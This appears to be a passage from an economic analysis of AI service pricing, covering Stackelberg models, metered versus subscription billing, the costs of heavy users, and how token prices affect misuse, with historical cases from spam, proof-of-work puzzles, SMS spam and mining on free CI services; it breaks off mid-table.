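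More users therefore give the provider a reason to add capacity, if the capacity is cheap enough. If c is the capacity per user and w the average weight, revenue per unit of capacity on one link rises towards w/(c + 1) as the number of users grows. When this limit is higher than the cost of a unit of capacity, a provider that adds capacity in proportion to its users becomes more profitable as it grows. In the table the limit is 4. At a cost of 3.50 per unit, the network with 8 users loses money and the one with 64 makes a profit. Başar and Srikant had already found this for a single link in *Revenue-maximizing pricing and capacity expansion in a many-users regime* (2002).

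In this model, heavy users benefit the provider because they pay for each unit. They have a larger w, which raises the average w, and with it the price and the revenue that pays for new capacity. On a flat fee, they would fill the link just as much but add nothing to revenue. Başar and Srikant treat traffic as free to carry once the capacity exists, so an AI provider would also have to subtract the cost of computing each token from its revenue.

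### Stackelberg models of AI services

Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, built a game of this kind and fitted it to real AI traffic. Their data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. Each "user" in the game is an app with a fixed number of tokens to buy. The app divides them among providers so as to keep its total cost down, where the cost of each token sent to a provider is

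price + congestion + delay − perceived value

with weights on congestion and delay. Congestion is the number of tokens a provider receives divided by its capacity, so apps get in each other's way. Perceived value covers quality and reputation, which nobody can observe directly. Guo and colleagues estimated it by looking for the values that best explained how apps had actually divided their traffic.

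One provider then chooses its price, up to some maximum, while its rivals' prices stay fixed. Its payoff is the price multiplied by the number of tokens it sells, without subtracting the cost of serving them.

Suppose an app needs 10 million tokens and can split them between two equally good providers, a leader and a rival. Congestion at each provider adds 10 cents to the cost per million tokens for every million the app sends there. The rival charges $2 per million. If the leader also charges $2, the app splits its tokens evenly and the leader earns $10 in revenue. If the leader charges $3, it sells only 2.5 million tokens and earns $7.50. The leader's revenue is highest at $2. The app buys 10 million tokens in total, whatever the leader charges.

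The fitted model explained about 90% of the variation in traffic in a market of 13 models and 8 coding apps. To find good prices quickly, Guo and colleagues merged the less important rivals into one. This method found prices that earned more than 95% of the highest possible profit in under 5% of the computing time of an exhaustive search. However, they estimated each provider's capacity from its traffic and official speed, and they used only the input price.

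The game assumes that each app's demand is fixed, so it can predict where tokens go but not whether a higher price would reduce their number. Other evidence from OpenRouter suggests that this assumption is reasonable for some customers but not for others. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use, found that demand as a whole responded little to price. Businesses with important tasks paid for expensive models, but hobbyists and automated development pipelines were very sensitive to price. When efficient models became cheaper, developers put them into more products and total use rose a lot.

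Providers could also charge by speed. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models buyers who differ in what they will pay, how much they need and how long they can wait. If the provider offers fast and slow tiers, buyers choose between them according to how long they can wait. Within a tier, the best price per task doesn't depend on how much the customer buys, which supports the usual API practice of charging everyone the same rate per token. With costs calibrated to real clusters of chips, two tiers earned 26% to 66% more profit than the best single tier.

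### When the provider chooses how much to use

An AI provider can influence the quantity a customer uses as well as the price, because it can make its model think for longer. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it, and on a metered plan the user pays for those tokens too. A telephone company could not make its customers talk for longer in this way.

Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, study a provider that sets a price per token and a default number of reasoning tokens. The user can keep the default, choose another number or leave. More reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, but with diminishing returns:

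chance of a correct answer = D + A(1 − e^(−br))

Here r is the number of reasoning tokens, D is the accuracy without reasoning, A is the most accuracy that reasoning can add, and b measures how quickly the gains level off. Gundogan and colleagues tested two small open models on five sets of mathematics and science questions, and the curve fit the results reasonably well.

If a correct answer is worth v to the user, and waiting for one more token costs them t, a user who chooses for themselves will pick

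r = (1/b) × log(vAb/(p + t))

or no reasoning at all if the price plus the waiting cost is at least vAb. The provider works this out in advance and sets its price and default accordingly.

The default number of reasoning tokens matters only if users get some benefit from not having to change it. Otherwise, they would reject any number except the one they prefer. The provider can use this benefit to raise the default until the user is just willing to keep it. Gundogan and colleagues give an example with competition mathematics problems, in which a correct answer is worth 250 units of money and the convenience of the default is worth 5. The provider's best price is about 0.0125 per token. At that price, under their formula, the user would choose roughly 1,800 reasoning tokens but accept a default of about 4,200. On two of the other sets of questions, the user would choose no reasoning but still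 accept a default that included some.

The fitted curves come from real models, but Gundogan and colleagues chose the values of money, time and convenience themselves. They also assume a single typical user, full information on both sides and no queue. Because no heavy users drive up costs for light ones, the game can be used to study how a provider might sell more tokens to one person, but not how it would divide costs among many.

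Competition doesn't remove the incentive to sell unnecessary reasoning. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider can answer medical questions with 70% accuracy at a cost of 25 cents or 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. The provider adds a 25% margin to its costs, and users value each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The cheaper setting creates $1.15 of value after costs, and the more expensive one creates only 80 cents. But the provider earns 6 cents on the first and 25 cents on the second, and users still prefer the more expensive setting to anything its only rival offers, so the provider chooses it. In experiments with open models, the loss from this kind of choice was as much as 19%. Because the providers all choose at the same time, this isn't a Stackelberg game, although users still respond to what they offer.

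Charging a fixed price per request reverses a company's incentive to have its model reason for longer. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) compares metered reasoning with a fixed price per request, set so that the average charge is the same. In one version, the company that sells the model rents computing time from a cloud provider. If reasoning is metered, each extra token brings in revenue as well as adding cost, and the company has the model reason for longer whenever the revenue is greater. If the price is fixed, each extra token only adds cost, so the company chooses the smaller amount of reasoning. Feng and Stiller measured five models on 106 programming tasks. For the three models with known prices, metered bills always rose faster than the cost of running the models.

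The better scheme depends on how much a correct answer is worth. Suppose more reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points, costs 10 cents to run, and adds a wait that the user would pay 5 cents to avoid. The extra reasoning is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than $3, since 5% of $3 is 15 cents, the running cost plus the value of the user's time. The metered service does better above $3, and the fixed price does better below it.

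Feng and Stiller study a fixed price per request. A subscription gives the provider a similar reason to save money by using less computing on each answer, because the fee stays the same however long the answer takes to compute. But subscribers also send more requests, because each additional one is free.

### Users who harm outsiders

In these models, users can slow each other down, but they don't harm anyone outside the service through, for example, spam or fraud. The profit-maximising price therefore need not equal the price that would reflect such harm.

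Suppose the heavy user among the ten is a spammer, and each unit of use does $15 of damage to strangers. A price that reflects the full cost would be $17, the provider's $2 cost plus the $15 of damage. The profit-seeking leader still charges $11, because it doesn't pay for the damage. That price would match the full cost only if the damage were $9 per unit. If competitors pushed the price down to the provider's cost, the spammer would buy 18 units and do $270 of damage, turning the surplus of $180 into a loss of $90.

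Raising everyone's price to $17 would cut the spammer to 3 units, but it would also drive out the nine light users, who do no harm. If only one provider raised its price, it would also lose business to cheaper rivals. If misusers behaved like the apps in Guo and colleagues' game, with a fixed number of tokens to buy, they would buy those tokens elsewhere and do the same harm.

If a provider knew which customer was the spammer, it could charge only that customer more. But an honest engineer with θ = 20 would buy the same amount as the spammer at every price, so no tariff can separate the two. The provider would have to look at what each customer does with the tokens, and none of the leaders in these models does that.

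## What do heavy users of AI subscriptions cost, and how have providers responded?

Whether a capped subscription makes money depends on how big the allowance is and how much of it people use. AI companies don't publish their allowances in tokens, so the research firm SemiAnalysis measured them. In June 2026 it bought every paid plan that OpenAI and Anthropic sold and ran long agentic coding jobs on each one until the plan reached its weekly cap. It then calculated what the same tokens would have cost on the API, which is the plan's API-equivalent value.

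SemiAnalysis tested $200 monthly plans and found that Anthropic's allows about $8,000 of use a month at API prices and OpenAI's about $14,000, or 40 and 70 times the fee. The usual rule of thumb had been about $2,000, according to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*, which describes the tests. The companies lose far less than these amounts on a subscriber, because API prices are well above the cost of the computing.

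### Measuring an allowance

A long coding job mixes several kinds of token, so using one to run a plan to its limit gives only a combined total for that kind of work. SemiAnalysis used a finer method in October. Megalaa and colleagues distinguished four kinds of token: fresh input, text that the provider stores in its cache, text that it reads back from the cache, and output. For each kind, they wrote a prompt that used as many of those tokens as possible and very few of the others, then sent it repeatedly and watched how far the plan's usage meter moved.

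The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a million output tokens move the weekly meter by two percentage points. The weekly limit is then 50 million output tokens, which would cost $1,000 at the API price of Claude Opus 5.5. If 100 million cached tokens move the meter by half a point, the limit is 20 billion cached tokens, which would cost $4,000. An agent that keeps rereading a long history would therefore get far more API value from this plan than someone who asks for long essays. The totals that Megalaa and colleagues published assume agent-style use, so they don't describe what an ordinary chat user could get.

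OpenAI later halved the allowance on its $200 plan. That alone would have cut the plan's value from the June figure of $14,000 to $7,000, slightly less than Anthropic's. But in the October tests, Anthropic's subscriptions were worth more than five times as much as OpenAI's. The halving can't explain a gap that large, so other limits or prices must also have changed, or the new method gave different results from the old one.

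A cut in API prices also lowers a plan's API-equivalent value, even if the subscriber gets as many tokens as before. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when Anthropic released it in June. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, so the same number of tokens is now worth a fifth less at API prices, though the provider's cost of serving them may not have changed.

### The break-even point

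To get from API-equivalent value to cost, SemiAnalysis assumed that API prices carry a gross margin of 75%. Gross margin is the share of the price that remains after the direct cost of providing the service. The calculation is then:

cost of full use = API-equivalent value × (1 − gross margin)

break-even utilisation = monthly fee ÷ cost of full use

Full use of the $8,000 plan costs Anthropic $2,000, so a subscriber's $200 payment covers the cost of using up to 10% of the plan. Full use of the $14,000 plan costs OpenAI $3,500, so the same payment covers up to about 6%.

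The $20 plans had higher break-even points than the $200 plans, which SemiAnalysis put at about 20% for Anthropic and 11.4% for OpenAI. Those figures imply that the $20 plans allowed about $400 of use at Anthropic and $700 at OpenAI, half as much per dollar as the $200 plans. OpenAI advertised its $100 plan as five times the use of its $20 plan, and its $200 plan as twenty times. The $200 plan therefore cost twice as much as the $100 plan but offered four times the use. OpenAI removed that volume discount when it halved the $200 plan's allowance.

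A subscriber can cost a provider more than they pay while staying well below the usage cap. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison estimates that he uses about $1,000 a month of each company's models at API prices. At a 75% margin, that usage costs each company $250, or $50 more than a $200 plan brings in. His usage is an eighth of the allowance that SemiAnalysis measured at Anthropic in June, and a fourteenth of OpenAI's.

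A provider can afford some customers who use their full allowance as long as average utilisation stays below the break-even point, but a few more of them can make the whole plan unprofitable. Suppose 100 people each pay $200 for a plan that costs the provider $2,000 to serve when fully used. Five use all of it and the other 95 use 4%. The heavy users cost $10,000 to serve and the light users $7,600, so the provider keeps $2,400 of the $20,000 it collects. If two of the light users start running agents all day and reach the cap, the provider loses $1,440.

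SemiAnalysis could measure how much usage a subscription allows, but not how much the typical customer uses. Its tests therefore can't confirm the Tom's Guide claim that most subscribers stay well below the break-even point, though that seems likely, since many people ask a chatbot only a few questions a day.

### How reliable is the 75% margin?

Anthropic published some of its financial accounts on 26 October 2026, when it filed to go public. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.28 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion. That leaves a gross margin of about 85%, noticeably higher than SemiAnalysis assumed.

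The $2.4 billion figure is uncertain. Another figure in the same breakdown exceeds the company's entire computing bill, so the article may have mixed up some categories. The $2.4 billion may also exclude computing for free users, which AI companies sometimes count as marketing.

The total computing bill gives a lower bound on the margin. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same six months, including training new models. If all of that had gone to serving customers, it would have used 55% of revenue and left a margin of 45%. Training takes a large share of the computing, so the real margin is higher.

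Both percentages cover Anthropic's whole business. The break-even calculation needs the margin on API prices alone, and this should be higher, because subscribers who use their plans heavily pay much less per token and pull the average down. The table shows how much the break-even point depends on the margin:

| Gross margin on API prices | Cost of fully using the $8,000 plan | Break-even | Cost of fully using the $14,000 plan | Break-even |
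|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,000 | 5% | $7,000 | 3% |
| 75% | $2,000 | 10% | $3,500 | 6% |
| 85% | $1,200 | 17% | $2,100 | 10% |
| 90% | $800 | 25% | $1,400 | 14% |

Someone who uses all of either plan's allowance costs the provider several times the fee in every row. It is much less certain that someone like Willison loses the company money, because at an 85% margin his $1,000 of use would cost it $150. Anthropic's accounts are also not enough to answer this for OpenAI, whose margin may be quite different.

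An average margin can also understate the cost of one more heavy user. In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. The company attributed this mainly to buying $5 billion of computing on short contracts, at significantly higher prices than it pays under long ones (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Those purchases made up about half of its computing and infrastructure expense for the quarter. When a provider has to rent extra machines at short notice, the cost of running a subscriber's agent all night is the price of those machines. If they cost twice as much as usual, the subscription breaks even at half as much usage.

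### Do subscriptions lose money as a whole?

Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take more than 40% of its inference compute, the computing used to run models for customers. If so, an API customer brings in about six times as much revenue per unit of computing as a subscriber.

The first of those figures looks too low. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts subscriptions at $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of revenue, based on the amended filing. Megalaa and colleagues call their numbers rough, and they may have counted only some of the plans. If subscriptions bring in 21% of revenue and use 40% of the computing, an API customer would still bring in about two and a half times as much as a subscriber for the same computing. The 40% is harder to check because it comes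 from SemiAnalysis's own model of the company.

Heavy users are clearly subsidised in the sense that they pay less than API customers would for the same usage, but subscribers as a group may well cover the cost of serving them. Usage-based sales brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, which leaves about $3.2 billion for subscriptions. If subscribers accounted for 40% of the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers, they cost just under $1 billion, less than a third of what they paid. Subscriptions would still have covered their share if the total cost were twice as high.

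### From weekly limits to metering

Anthropic's subscriptions originally relied mainly on a usage limit that reset every five hours. A week has more than 33 five-hour periods. Someone who works 40 hours a week fills about eight of them, while an agent that runs nonstop can fill them all. One subscriber could therefore cost four times as much to serve as another, even if both stayed within the limit.

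In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits starting at the end of August. It said some customers were running Claude Code, its coding agent, continuously in the background, and others were breaking the rules by sharing accounts or reselling access. The company expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. A weekly limit restricts all of these groups without the provider having to tell them apart. If the limit allows ten full periods' worth of use, an office worker will never reach it, but a continuously running agent or three people sharing a login in shifts will use it up in about two days.

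In 2026 Anthropic also stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover usage by third-party agent tools. Such a tool can keep a plan near its cap, which few people typing questions would do. It can also be expensive if it uses the cache poorly. If an agent resends a 100,000-token history with each request to Opus 5.5, that text costs 2 cents at API prices when it comes from the cache and 40 cents when it doesn't. A provider can design its own program to use the cache well, but it has less control over other developers' programs.

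OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on models from several companies, also moved towards metered billing in 2026. Anthropic has moved its business seats in the same direction. Smaller teams can still buy seats with a usage allowance for $20 to $125 per person a month, but the self-service Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats, is fully metered.

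Some of these customers were surprised by how much they had been using. Palazzolo's *Rising AI Costs Are Becoming a Problem For Even Investors* reports that a partner at a large venture capital fund gave five employees usage-based Claude accounts, and that the cost rose to over $1,000 a day each as they turned to more advanced models. It also reports that Uber spent its 2026 AI budget within months. At $1,000 a day, an employee would use up the $8,000 that SemiAnalysis measured in a $200 plan in eight days. The cap on a flat-rate plan would have stopped the fund's employees, but with metered accounts the fund was billed for everything they used.

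Newer and more expensive models put more pressure on flat rates. Subscribers pay nothing extra to use the best model, though they reach their cap sooner. Models less than about six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, so customers move to new models quickly (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, at about double the API price of its Opus model, it planned to include it in subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use it unless Anthropic found enough capacity to restore it to the plans.

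US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days, so it never carried out that plan as announced. Among individual subscribers, only those on Pro now have to pay for all their Fable use with credits.

### Advertised limits and reversals

Providers mostly describe a plan's allowance relative to their other plans. OpenAI promised "expanded" Codex use on its $20 plan and described the allowances of its more expensive plans as multiples of that. Buyers of the "20x" plan knew it allowed 20 times as much use as the $20 plan, but not how many tokens either plan included. When OpenAI halved the $200 plan's allowance, it also removed the multiples from its pricing page.

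Subscribers who suspect that a provider has cut their usage allowance have little evidence. The usage meter looks the same before and after a cut, and a job that uses more of the allowance than one last month may just have been harder. Showing that the allowance has shrunk requires repeating the same controlled requests over time, as SemiAnalysis does. Customers who pay by usage, by contrast, can see a price rise on the public price list.

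Competition has also pushed limits upwards. OpenAI repeatedly reset its subscribers' usage meters early, giving them a fresh allowance at no extra charge. Resets mostly benefit people who have already hit their cap. Megalaa and colleagues think the goodwill from these resets helped Codex win many new users. They also say this goodwill forced Anthropic to withdraw planned cuts to its own subscriptions several times, because the company feared the public reaction.

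The heaviest users may cost the most to serve, but they're also among the most likely to notice a change in limits, complain publicly and switch. That makes it hard for a company to tighten its plans alone. MacKie-Mason and Varian expected competition to spread metered pricing. AI companies are extending it to business customers, but competition for individual subscribers is slowing its spread.

### The case for cheap subscriptions

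A provider can lose money on a subscription and still profit overall if the subscription leads to larger sales. Suppose a provider loses $300 a month on an engineer's subscription for six months, a total of $1,800. The engineer's employer then starts spending $10,000 a month on the API, which earns the provider $7,500 a month at a 75% margin. Over a year, that contract would earn $90,000, enough to cover the losses on 50 such subscriptions.

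Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In September 2026 its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before. Lorica attributes this to customers who started small. The figure doesn't show how many of them began with a cheap subscription, or how many would have signed up for the API anyway.

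Cheap plans also reach people who would never pay API rates. A student might pay at most $100 a month for usage that costs the provider $80 and would be billed at $320 on the API. At API prices, the student would buy much less or nothing. With a $100 subscription, the student gets the full amount and the provider makes $20. Economists call charging different groups different prices for the same thing price discrimination, and it can leave both sides better off. Comparing the student's fee with the $320 API price exaggerates the subsidy, because the student would never have paid $320.

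For this to work, the provider has to stop businesses that would pay API rates from using the cheap plans instead. Several of the restrictions would help with this. Subscriptions don't include API access, weekly limits stop one account from serving a whole office, and ending coverage for third-party tools keeps people from building automated systems on a $20 plan. A provider could want all of these rules even if its heaviest subscribers cost it less than they paid.

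Light users don't necessarily get a bad deal either. Like the Bell System's customers, many may accept a higher average price to avoid metered billing, and their fees can pay for a generous usage cap that attracts enthusiasts.

The argument is stronger when a provider has spare capacity. Franzen notes that Anthropic's contracts can require it to pay for computing capacity for years, even if it doesn't use that capacity. If a machine would otherwise be idle, letting a subscriber's agent use it costs the provider little more than electricity. Full average cost then overstates what the subscriber costs the provider, so even a very heavy user may be worth having.

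### The case against them

In the third quarter, however, demand for Anthropic's machines was high enough that it was paying extra to rent more. When capacity is that short, serving a subscriber means either giving up API sales worth two and a half to six times as much or renting replacement capacity at short-contract prices. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions lower Anthropic's revenue by about $36 million per megawatt of data-centre electrical capacity. The estimate assumes that API customers would have bought the freed capacity at current prices. That is reasonable for a small amount during a shortage, but if Anthropic closed all its subscriptions at once, it would probably have to cut prices to sell so much.

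Subscribers are also likely to use more of their allowances, because agents let them do so without extra effort. Providers break even on the top plans only if average use stays within 6% to 25% of the June allowances. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that token use has grown faster than the cost per token has fallen, so subscriptions have become more expensive to serve. Past light use is therefore a poor guide to future costs, and raising the fee for everyone to cover those costs would drive away light users first.

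Subscriptions may not bring in enough money to justify offering them. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but only about 50 million of them paid for a consumer plan. Willison calculates that one to two billion subscribers paying $10 to $20 a month would take four years to cover $1 trillion of infrastructure. Companies that spend $200 or more a month on each employee would cover it much faster. On this view, subscriptions are mainly worth keeping as advertising, which is expensive because they take 40% of the inference computing.

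Free extra use also leads to waste. At a 75% margin, the last tenth of the $8,000 plan's allowance costs Anthropic $200 to provide, even if the subscriber would have given it up for $5. The same gap lets resellers buy use cheaply and resell it for less than the API price.

Much of this disagreement depends on how the computing would otherwise be used. A cheap plan brings in extra revenue if the machines would have sat idle or if the subscriber is a student who can't afford the API. But if a business would have paid list price for the same computing, the provider loses that sale by serving a heavy subscriber instead. Both can happen at the same provider in the same week, which helps explain why Anthropic has kept its subscriptions, put a separate limit on its most expensive model, and offered to bring that model back into the plans when it had spare capacity.

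## When does the price of tokens limit misuse?

Based on the June 2026 measurements, a subscriber who uses Anthropic's $200 plan up to its cap pays about a fortieth of the API price per token. For someone sending scam messages, that discount could turn a loss into a profit or make no practical difference, depending on how much each message earns.

### The misuser's rule

Someone who misuses a model for money will go ahead when they expect an act to bring in more than it costs:

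s·v > p·t + o

Here s is the chance that the act succeeds, v is what a success is worth, t is the number of tokens it takes, and p is the price of a token. The last term, o, covers all other costs, such as sending the message, the misuser's own time and the risk of punishment.

Suppose a scam message takes 5,000 tokens and one message in 10,000 brings in $100. The expected yield, s·v, is 1 cent. A second kind of act also takes 5,000 tokens but has an expected yield of $100. If there are no other costs, the results are:

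| Access | Cost of 5,000 tokens | Message yielding 1 cent | Act yielding $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| API at $10 per million tokens | 5 cents | loses 4 cents | gains $99.95 |
| Plan 40 times cheaper | 0.125 cents | gains 0.875 cents | gains almost $100 |
| Small model at $0.10 per million | 0.05 cents | gains 0.95 cents | gains almost $100 |

An act stops being profitable when the token price exceeds (s·v − o)/t. For the message, this threshold is $2 per million tokens, which is between the plan's effective token price and the API price. For the $100 act, it is $20,000 per million tokens, a price that would drive away all of a provider's honest customers.

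Other costs lower the limit on token spending. If sending the message costs 0.9 cents, only 0.1 cents is left for tokens. Using the plan is then no longer profitable, but using the small model still is.

A misuser deciding whether to buy a subscription has to count the fee as a cost. Someone who uses only a tenth of the allowance pays 1.25 cents per message instead of 0.125, and loses money. Once they have paid, though, they will send any message that earns more than o until they reach the cap. Only people who use nearly all of their allowance get the full discount, which an automated spam operation can easily do.

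The small model limits what a frontier provider can achieve by raising its price. A misuser will pay for the better model only if

(extra chance of success) × v > extra cost of tokens

In the example, the frontier model on the API costs 4.95 cents more per message. If each success earns $100, the frontier model has to add about five successes per 10,000 messages to be worth the extra cost. If the small model gets one success in 10,000 and the frontier model gets two, the misuser will use the small one. Raising the frontier price would then have no effect on the amount of spam.

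### What spam earned

In spring 2008, a group of computer scientists measured s for email spam. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. Over 26 days, Storm tried to send almost 350 million of these emails. Mail servers accepted roughly 83 million, 10,522 people visited the copied site, and 28 tried to buy something, which is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails Storm tried to send.

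The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,732, or about $8 per million emails. Hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost just under $80 per million, about ten times as much. Storm's operators still kept sending it, probably because they were selling through their own network, so their main cost was the work of a few programmers. The researchers estimated that the whole campaign could take in about $3.5 million a year. They warned that the estimate came from a single campaign and that they couldn't confirm the 28 buyers would have paid.

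Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, used this kind of evidence to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Because spam earns so little, it is sensitive to small increases in cost. Rao and Reiley recommended raising spam merchants' operating costs, for instance by making it harder for them to process payments. They argued, in a passage quoted in *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, that this could make many campaigns unprofitable at the going rate of $20 to $50 per million emails.

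### Charging senders in computing time

Because email cost almost nothing to send, Dwork and Naor proposed in 1992 that the sender's computer should have to spend time solving a puzzle for each email. The recipient's computer could quickly check the answer. Someone who sent a few emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer would need a great many computers.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A basic computer, with electricity and a share of an internet connection, cost a spammer about $1 a day. A spammer with 100 machines who wanted to earn $100 a day therefore had to take in $2 a day per machine. Spammers were charging around 0.005 cents per email, but they had once charged as much as 0.1 cents, and advertisers with high profit margins could afford that again. At that price, a machine would have to send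 2,000 emails to take in $2. To hold each machine to 2,000 emails a day, the puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day. Spammers would buy machines that solved the puzzles up to four times faster than the slowest ones. After allowing for that, Laurie and Clayton found that honest senders could send only about eight times their average number of emails.

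Spammers could also hijack computers instead of buying them. If they hijacked a million, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 emails a day. Each puzzle would then have to take almost six minutes, and honest users could send only about four times their average number of emails.

Many people send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton looked at one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider and found that the two limits would have stopped 0.6% and 1.6% of them from sending all their usual email. Many people turned on their computers only shortly before sending, so they also counted by the hour, and the shares rose to 5% and 13%. Laurie and Clayton concluded that no single puzzle could stop spam without also stopping too many honest senders.

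A price on tokens can separate honest users from spammers better than these puzzles could. Honest email users and spammers differed too little in how much computing they could do per message, whereas many honest users of AI get far more value from each token than a spammer does. A business that values an answer at $1 will pay 5 cents for it, but a spammer who expects to earn 1 cent from it won't.

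Other parts of Laurie and Clayton's argument do apply to token prices. Someone using a stolen account doesn't pay for tokens, whatever the price. And a price can stop only misuse that earns less than the tokens cost. Clayton wrote in a 2018 message that requiring senders to do computation would only "freeze out low profit-margin spam" (quoted in Horsfall, 2018, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*).

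### Text messages on unlimited plans

Text messages were once expensive to send in bulk. Cloudmark, which sells spam protection, noted that falling prices and unlimited bundles made bulk texting cheaper for attackers. By early 2013, most text-message spam in North America came from phones on prepaid unlimited plans, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mobile phone spam*. Even on these plans, a phone could send only about one message a second, and the phone company would eventually shut it down.

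The spammer's cost per message was therefore the price of the plan divided by the number of messages sent before the shutdown. If a plan costs $50 and the phone company takes 28 hours to act, the spammer sends about 100,000 messages at 0.05 cents each. If the company acts after 17 minutes, the spammer sends about 1,000 at 5 cents each. Acting faster raises the spammer's cost per message a hundredfold without changing what the company charges anyone else.

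In practice, detection was slow. *Understanding SMS Spam in a Large Cellular Network* (Jiang, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied about 79,000 phone numbers that customers of a large American carrier had reported for spam. Half of the numbers sent more than 100,000 messages in a month. Recipients reported fewer than one spam message in 10,000, and reported under 3% of the numbers within an hour of the spam starting. Jiang and colleagues also tested an automatic method that looked for unreported numbers behaving like a reported one at the same place and time. It found 5,100 spam numbers in a month with 99.4% accuracy, and it caught 72% of them at least ten hours before a user's report, which is enough time to send 36,000 messages at one a second.

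Spammers treated their accounts as disposable. More than half of the numbers had been open for only a day when they were first reported. The numbers behind one campaign usually used the same type of device. The spammer had often bought them within a few days of each other, so bulk purchases were a useful warning sign.

India tried using a price instead. *The Telecommunication Tariff (Sixty Fifth Amendment) Order, 2020* explains how TRAI, the country's telecoms regulator, introduced a minimum price for text messages and why it later gave up on it. In 2012, TRAI found that telemarketers were using discounted packages on ordinary phone lines to send bulk advertising. It limited the discount to 100 messages a day per SIM and set a minimum price of 50 paise for every message after that. This was about one US cent at the time, hundreds of times the price of sending a spam email.

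Sending 100,000 messages in a month from one SIM would have cost at least 48,500 rupees (roughly $900) in these charges. A spammer with 34 SIMs could have sent them all at the discounted rate. TRAI acknowledged that spammers might be using banks of SIMs and that these were hard to identify.

Complaints about unwanted messages and calls were still rising in 2017, though they might have risen faster without the price. The price also cost honest bulk senders money. People connected with Indian Railways complained that the railway had to pay 50 paise for each message about operations and train safety.

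TRAI's 2018 rules required businesses to register before sending commercial messages and phone companies to use technology to detect spam. TRAI dropped the minimum price in June 2020. Some companies wanted to keep it as an extra safeguard, arguing that the new controls acted only after spam had gone out and that spammers could switch SIMs. TRAI replied that sellers checked a buyer's identity and address before providing a SIM, so phone companies could trace a spammer who changed numbers and disconnect all of that person's lines.

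### Cryptocurrency mining on free computers

Free computing services offer a cleaner test of the rule. Some companies give software developers a free monthly allowance to run automated tests of their code on the company's machines. People used these allowances to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by having a computer do calculations. Mining hardly ever fails and the coins have a public price, so a miner knows almost exactly how much an hour of computing will earn.

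Mining cryptocurrency on free machines brings in very little. LayerCI's *Crypto miners are killing free CI* describes a miner, apparently in Vietnam, who could earn $2.50 a month from each free machine. At that rate, 60 machines would match a full-time local wage. GitHub (2021), which hosts software projects, blamed a surge in cryptocurrency prices for a significant increase in abuse. In the rule, a rise in v has the same effect as a fall in cost.

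Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robbery on DevOps*, found 1,974 cases of mining on these services. Together, the cases brought in more than $20,000 a month, and some had lasted up to 33 months.

The free allowance cost providers far more than it earned the miners. In *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, Morin (2022) estimated that a group mining on free GitHub accounts would need several thousand of them to earn $137. At GitHub's cheapest price, the same computing would have cost about $103,000. Even if GitHub had charged 1% of that price, the miners would have paid about $1,030 to earn $137.

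Other estimates of the losses are also large, though they vary. Netlify (2024), a web hosting company, traced a campaign that mined about $6,500 in total while using computing worth perhaps $20,000 to $30,000 a month across all its victims. A report published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, estimated that the provider of an AI computing platform lost up to $53 for each dollar of profit made by miners who used its free trials.

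Providers responded by making accounts harder to get or by ending the free allowance:

- GitLab (2021), a rival of GitHub, began requiring new users to give a valid bank card before they could use free computing time. Two months later, it limited the free minutes for new public projects.
- In a later proposal, *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*, GitLab's staff reported that the card rule had helped but that mining was increasing again. They wanted to store card details that would show when several accounts used the same card.
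- Heroku, which runs customers' applications, ended its free plans in 2022. Heroku's *Next Chapter* says its teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of them.

Li and colleagues proposed keeping the service free but raising miners' costs with software that adds short delays to every job. The delays badly hurt mining because it has to finish a series of calculations on time. In their tests, the delays made mining unprofitable but slowed 94% of ordinary jobs by less than 10%. Unlike India's minimum price, this approach puts most of the burden on miners.

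### Which AI misuse depends on the price?

The token counts in this table are assumptions, because criminals don't usually disclose how many tokens they use. The costs are based on late-2026 list prices for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Luna.

| Task | Tokens | Fable | Luna |
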